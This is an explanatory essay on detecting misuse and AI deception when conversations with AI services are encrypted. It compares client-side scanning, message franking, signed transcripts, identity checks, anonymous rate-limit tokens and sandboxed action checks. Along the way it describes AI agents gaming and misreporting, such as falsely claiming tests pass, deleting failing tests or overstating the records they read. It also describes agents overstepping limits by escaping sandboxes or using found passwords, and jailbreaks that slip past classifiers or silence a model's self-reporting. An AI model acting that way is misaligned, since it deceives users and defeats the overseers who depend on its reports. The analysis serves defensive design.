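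Apple postponed the plan in September 2021 after protests that included a petition EFF supporters delivered with more than 60,000 signatures. It dropped the plan in December 2022 but explained why only the next year, when a child safety group asked, according to TidBITS's *Apple Explains Pullback from CSAM Photo-Scanning* (2023). Apple said scanning could give data thieves new openings, lead to bulk surveillance and create a desire to search other encrypted messages (IAPP's *Apple details CSAM scanning halt* (2023)).

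Fourteen security researchers had made a similar case in *Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson et al., October 2021). They argue that a scanner on a server can check only what people upload, while one on a phone can reach notes that its owner never meant to send. Only policy would keep the phone scanner from searching for other things. The list of targets has to be secret, so users couldn't tell if a government had added to it. Someone could also alter an abuse image until its hash matched that of a protest photo, then get the altered image onto the list. Scanning on the device is also less effective than on a server, because criminals can study the scanner and it can't compare many accounts.

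The argument for scanning starts with the loss of monitoring under encryption. Child Safety in Europe's *Balancing Cybersecurity, Privacy and Child Protection in detecting Child Sexual Abuse* (2025), an advocacy paper, says that Facebook's reports of child sexual abuse fell by 40% after the platform introduced end-to-end encryption. The drop shows how much a platform's monitoring can shrink, though it doesn't measure how much abuse went undetected.

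*Thoughts on Child Safety on Commodity Platforms* (2022) argues that the value of scanning depends on whose device it runs on. Offenders who trade images will use modified apps that don't report them. A child being groomed has no reason to modify the app, so a language model on the child's phone could detect the grooming, warn the child and suggest reporting the conversation. The paper also proposes that child-protection groups publicly vouch for the list of banned images. This would make secret additions harder but wouldn't stop a government from openly demanding a broader list.

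An intruder who asks an AI service for a port scanner controls the device that sends the prompt. The provider's app could run a small classifier on the prompt before encrypting it, but the intruder could remove the classifier or try rewordings offline until one passed. Many business customers write their own software to connect to the model instead of using the provider's app. Requiring a cryptographic proof that the classifier had cleared each prompt would stop the intruder from removing it, but not from testing rewordings offline.

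The user is the potential victim of deception, so they want the check to work. If a coding agent reports that all tests pass, a program on the customer's machine can run the tests again. Like the antivirus software that Abelson and colleagues contrast with client-side scanning, this program would protect the user. It would still miss a lie that nothing on the device contradicts, such as a false claim about why the agent chose one design over another.

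### Reports with proof of what was sent

Platforms also rely on users to report abuse. Pfefferkorn's *Content-Oblivious Trust and Safety Techniques* surveyed online services that together have billions of users, and found that more of them used abuse reports than any other method of detecting abuse. CDT's *Outside Looking In* (2021) concludes that user reports and analysis of metadata (such as who contacts whom, and when) are the methods most likely to preserve the guarantees of encryption.

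When messages are encrypted, a platform can't easily tell whether a reported message is genuine. Facebook introduced message franking to solve this. Suppose Bob sends Alice a threat. His app sends the encrypted message along with a commitment, a value that hides the message but fits no other. The platform uses a secret key to compute a tag for the commitment, and passes everything on to Alice. Her app decrypts the message and rejects it if it doesn't fit the commitment, so she can report any message it shows her. To report the threat, she sends the platform the message, the tag and a key that opens the commitment. She can't frame Bob, because she can't forge a tag or find another message that fits the commitment. The platform learns nothing about messages that nobody reports.

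Alice can still mislead the platform by leaving messages out. Suppose she tells a joke and then says that her dog has died, and Bob laughs at the joke. If she reports only the last two messages, Bob seems to be laughing about the dog. *Transcript Franking for Encrypted Messaging* (Namavari and Ristenpart, 2025) solves this with four counters, which record how many messages each person has sent and received. The platform includes the current counts in its tags, so omitting the joke leaves a gap in the numbers.

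None of this helps if the recipient is content with the message. Two offenders who trade images, for example, won't report each other. The services in Pfefferkorn's survey rated user reports the most useful method for nine of twelve kinds of abuse, according to Brookings' *Why encryption and online safety go hand in hand*. The exceptions were child sexual abuse imagery, child sexual exploitation and spam.

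### When the other party is a model

An intruder who asks a model for a port scanner and gets one has no reason to report the exchange. The victim is not in the conversation and has nothing to report until the attack. The model could file a report itself, but it would then be acting as a monitor, and a jailbreak that got it to help might also stop it from reporting. A user report could reveal a stolen account if the service keeps a conversation history and the real owner finds unfamiliar conversations in it.

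User reports are better suited to catching deception, because the person the model misled is the one who received the message. But the complaint is then about the provider's own product, and a franking tag isn't enough to support it. Only the holder of the platform's secret key can check the tag, so a regulator or court would have to trust the provider to check it.

In *VCT*, Xing, Li and colleagues (2026) propose transcripts that anyone can verify. Each question and answer gets a fingerprint that also depends on the previous fingerprint, so changing an old answer would change every later fingerprint. If the user edits a question or asks for a new answer, the conversation branches instead of overwriting the original. The system combines the fingerprints of all branches and conversations into a single account fingerprint, which the user and the server both sign. For 21 KB of text, this adds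 0.9% to storage. Xing and colleagues point to lawsuits against Character Technologies and OpenAI in which the plaintiffs submitted complete chat records as evidence.

Signed transcripts would also help a customer who is suspended over a port scan when the provider keeps no conversations. The customer could submit the transcript, and the provcould confirm that nobody had edited it. If the service hides the text from the provider, an enclave would have to sign the transcript, or the signature would have to cover the encrypted messages.

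The main weakness of relying on user reports to detect deception is that users report only the lies they notice. A signed transcript can show that the model wrote something false, but not whether it was lying or mistaken.

### Identity checks and tiered access

A conversation about port scanning often doesn't show whether the customer has permission to scan the network. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme tries to establish such facts about customers before giving them its more permissive models. OpenAI launched it in February 2026 and added more tiers in April for people willing to verify themselves as defenders, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes this as a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who uses them.

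Individuals who want trusted cyber access from OpenAI have to pass a government ID check (Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*). OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* says applicants may also have to describe the defensive work they want to do. They may use the access only on systems they own or have permission to test. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber common issues and troubleshooting* adds that individuals need a hardware security key, which existing members had to set up by 1 October 2026. Someone who steals a password can't log in without the key.

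Companies can run similar checks on their own staff. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes a gateway between a company's employees and several AI vendors. Developers sign in with a token tied to their corporate identity and never hold the vendor's key. If a bank used such a gateway, someone who stole a developer's token would have to go through the bank's own systems, and the bank would know whose token it was.

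These checks make misuse riskier for the user, but they mostly establish who the user is. Axios reports that OpenAI combines identity checks with monitoring. If the provider can't read the conversations, it can't tell whether an approved tester has started scanning strangers' networks. A front company with real staff and a plausible website might also pass the checks. The provider could still give investigators a name after an attack, but without the conversations they would struggle to link the attack to the account.

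Identity checks do nothing to detect deception, since a model can mislead a verified customer as easily as an anonymous one.

### Limiting use without identifying the user

A provider that checks users' identities knows who sent each request, even if it can't read the request. Anonymous tokens let the provider limit each person's use without knowing which requests are theirs.

Privacy Pass, a protocol for such tokens, can use blind signatures. In a toy version, all arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by 55. The user picks a random number, 9, and a secret factor, 2, then computes 9 × 2³ = 72, which leaves 17, and sends 17 to the issuer. The issuer signs it by raising it to a secret power, 27, which leaves 8. The user divides 8 by the secret factor to get 4. The token is the pair (9, 4), and anyone can check it because 4³ = 64, which leaves 9. The issuer has seen only 17 and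 8, so it can't recognise the token later. The issuer gives each verified user a fixed number of tokens, and the service accepts each token once.

Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) proposes using such systems for AI agents that visit websites. The company operating the agents would vouch that each user gets, say, 100 tokens an hour. Nobody can revoke ordinary tokens, so an attacker can keep using the ones already issued. A newer design, Anonymous Credit Tokens, gives the user one credential with a hidden balance and replaces it after every use. A service that detected an attack could presumably refuse to issue the replacement.

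*STAR* (Akama, Nakatsuka and colleagues, 2026) proposes a faster method whose intended uses include AI services that handle sensitive subjects such as health. An enclave turns the user's credential, the current period and a counter into a one-time identifier, and the service rejects any identifier it has seen before. One processor core can handle about 13,900 requests a second. The method relies on an identity check at registration to stop people from opening several accounts.

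*ZK API Usage Credits*, by Crapis and Buterin, adds a financial penalty for reusing a ticket. Users pay a deposit and get numbered tickets for anonymous requests. Each ticket defines a line, y = k + ax, where k is the user's secret key, a depends on the ticket, and x depends on the prompt. Each request reveals one point on the line, which isn't enough to find k. If k = 5 and a = 3, a prompt with x = 2 reveals the point (2, 11). A user who reuses the ticket for a prompt with x = 4 also reveals (4, 17). From these two points, the service can work out that k is 5 and take the deposit.

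They also propose a second deposit. If a request breaks the provider's rules, it can destroy this deposit but not keep it, so the provider doesn't profit from false accusations. But the provider has to know what the request said to apply the penalty. If the text is hidden, the penalty works only when a monitor inside the hidden computation can send out a verdict.

Rate limits are most useful against attacks that need many attempts. Suppose each variation of a jailbreak prompt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of working. An attacker limited to 100 requests an hour would need about ten hours on average, and one limited to 100 a day would need about ten days. But these limits could also block a legitimate coding agent, which may need more than 100 requests an hour. An intruder who needs only two questions, asked days apart, would stay within either limit.

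Anonymous tokens also limit oversight, because the provider of an encrypted service can't notice that one customer's traffic has suddenly tripled if it can't link requests to accounts. Commenters on Crapis and Buterin's proposal doubt that the anonymity would hold, because response times and answer lengths could link a user's requests, and the prompts themselves might identify the user. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (2026) examines the risk that a provider could identify users by comparing anonymous prompts with the writing of known users. Hiding the text would remove that risk, but response times and answer lengths could still link a user's requests.

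Anonymity can be combined with tiered access. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) describes credentials that prove a fact such as "KYC approved" (the holder has passed an identity check) without revealing personal data. A security tester could prove to the AI provider that they belong to a trusted tier without giving their name.

Like identity checks, tokens don't detect deception. They can limit how much a misbehaving agent does before it runs out.

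### Checks on an agent's actions

An agent's actions have to be readable to the systems that carry them out. A model may compute entirely on ciphertext, but if it orders a pizza, the restaurant must be able to read the order. Cloudflare gives the example of a user who asks an agent for a pizza costing no more than $20, which the agent needs something like a virtual credit card to buy. The card issuer could enforce the $20 limit regardless of how the model interpreted the request. For larger payments, the issuer could ask the user to confirm the amount and the recipient.

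Code execution allows similar checks. Suppose an agent at a bank writes a port scanner and runs it in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose firewall allows connections only to addresses on the bank's list. The agent can scan the bank's own network, but any attempt to scan another network fails and triggers an alert. This check is simpler than judging intent from the conversation, because the firewall only has to compare an address with a list.

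Checks outside the hidden computation protect against misuse when someone other than the attacker controls the environment. They could stop a thief who takes over a bank's agent, but an intruder who copies a script and runs it on their own machine faces only the victim's defences. These checks also do little about harmful information. Reading instructions for making a toxin triggers no check, though a supplier might later question an order for the ingredients.

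An agent can also do harm while obeying every rule. The agent that found a password in a bank's payment software and used it to open a customer database would look like an authorised user. Catching it would require a database that gives each agent a separate credential and refuses shared passwords. Sandboxes can fail too, as they did when OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents broke into Hugging Face.

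Websites have trouble telling one agent from another. Cloudflare notes that agents from the same company share network addresses and software, so a website that blocks an attack from one may block every honest user of that company's agents. With anonymous tokens, a website could limit the attacker without learning who anybody is.

Records of actions are the most useful evidence of deception available outside the hidden computation. A code repository records an agent's deletion of failing tests, and a hospital's file log can show that a model opened only half of the patient records it claimed to have read. A program could compare an agent's reports with these logs, and the agent would have to tamper with the logs to hide a false claim about its actions. As with signed transcripts, a mismatch proves that the report is false but not that the model represented it as false. The comparison also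 fails when the model misleads by omission, for example by opening every file but leaving a drug's risks out of its summary.

Developers are starting to hide some of these actions as well. *PrivateX402* proposes routing payments between AI agents through an enclave, so that no single party can watch or block them. A user could still limit how much money an agent starts with, but a payment company could no longer look for suspicious transfers.
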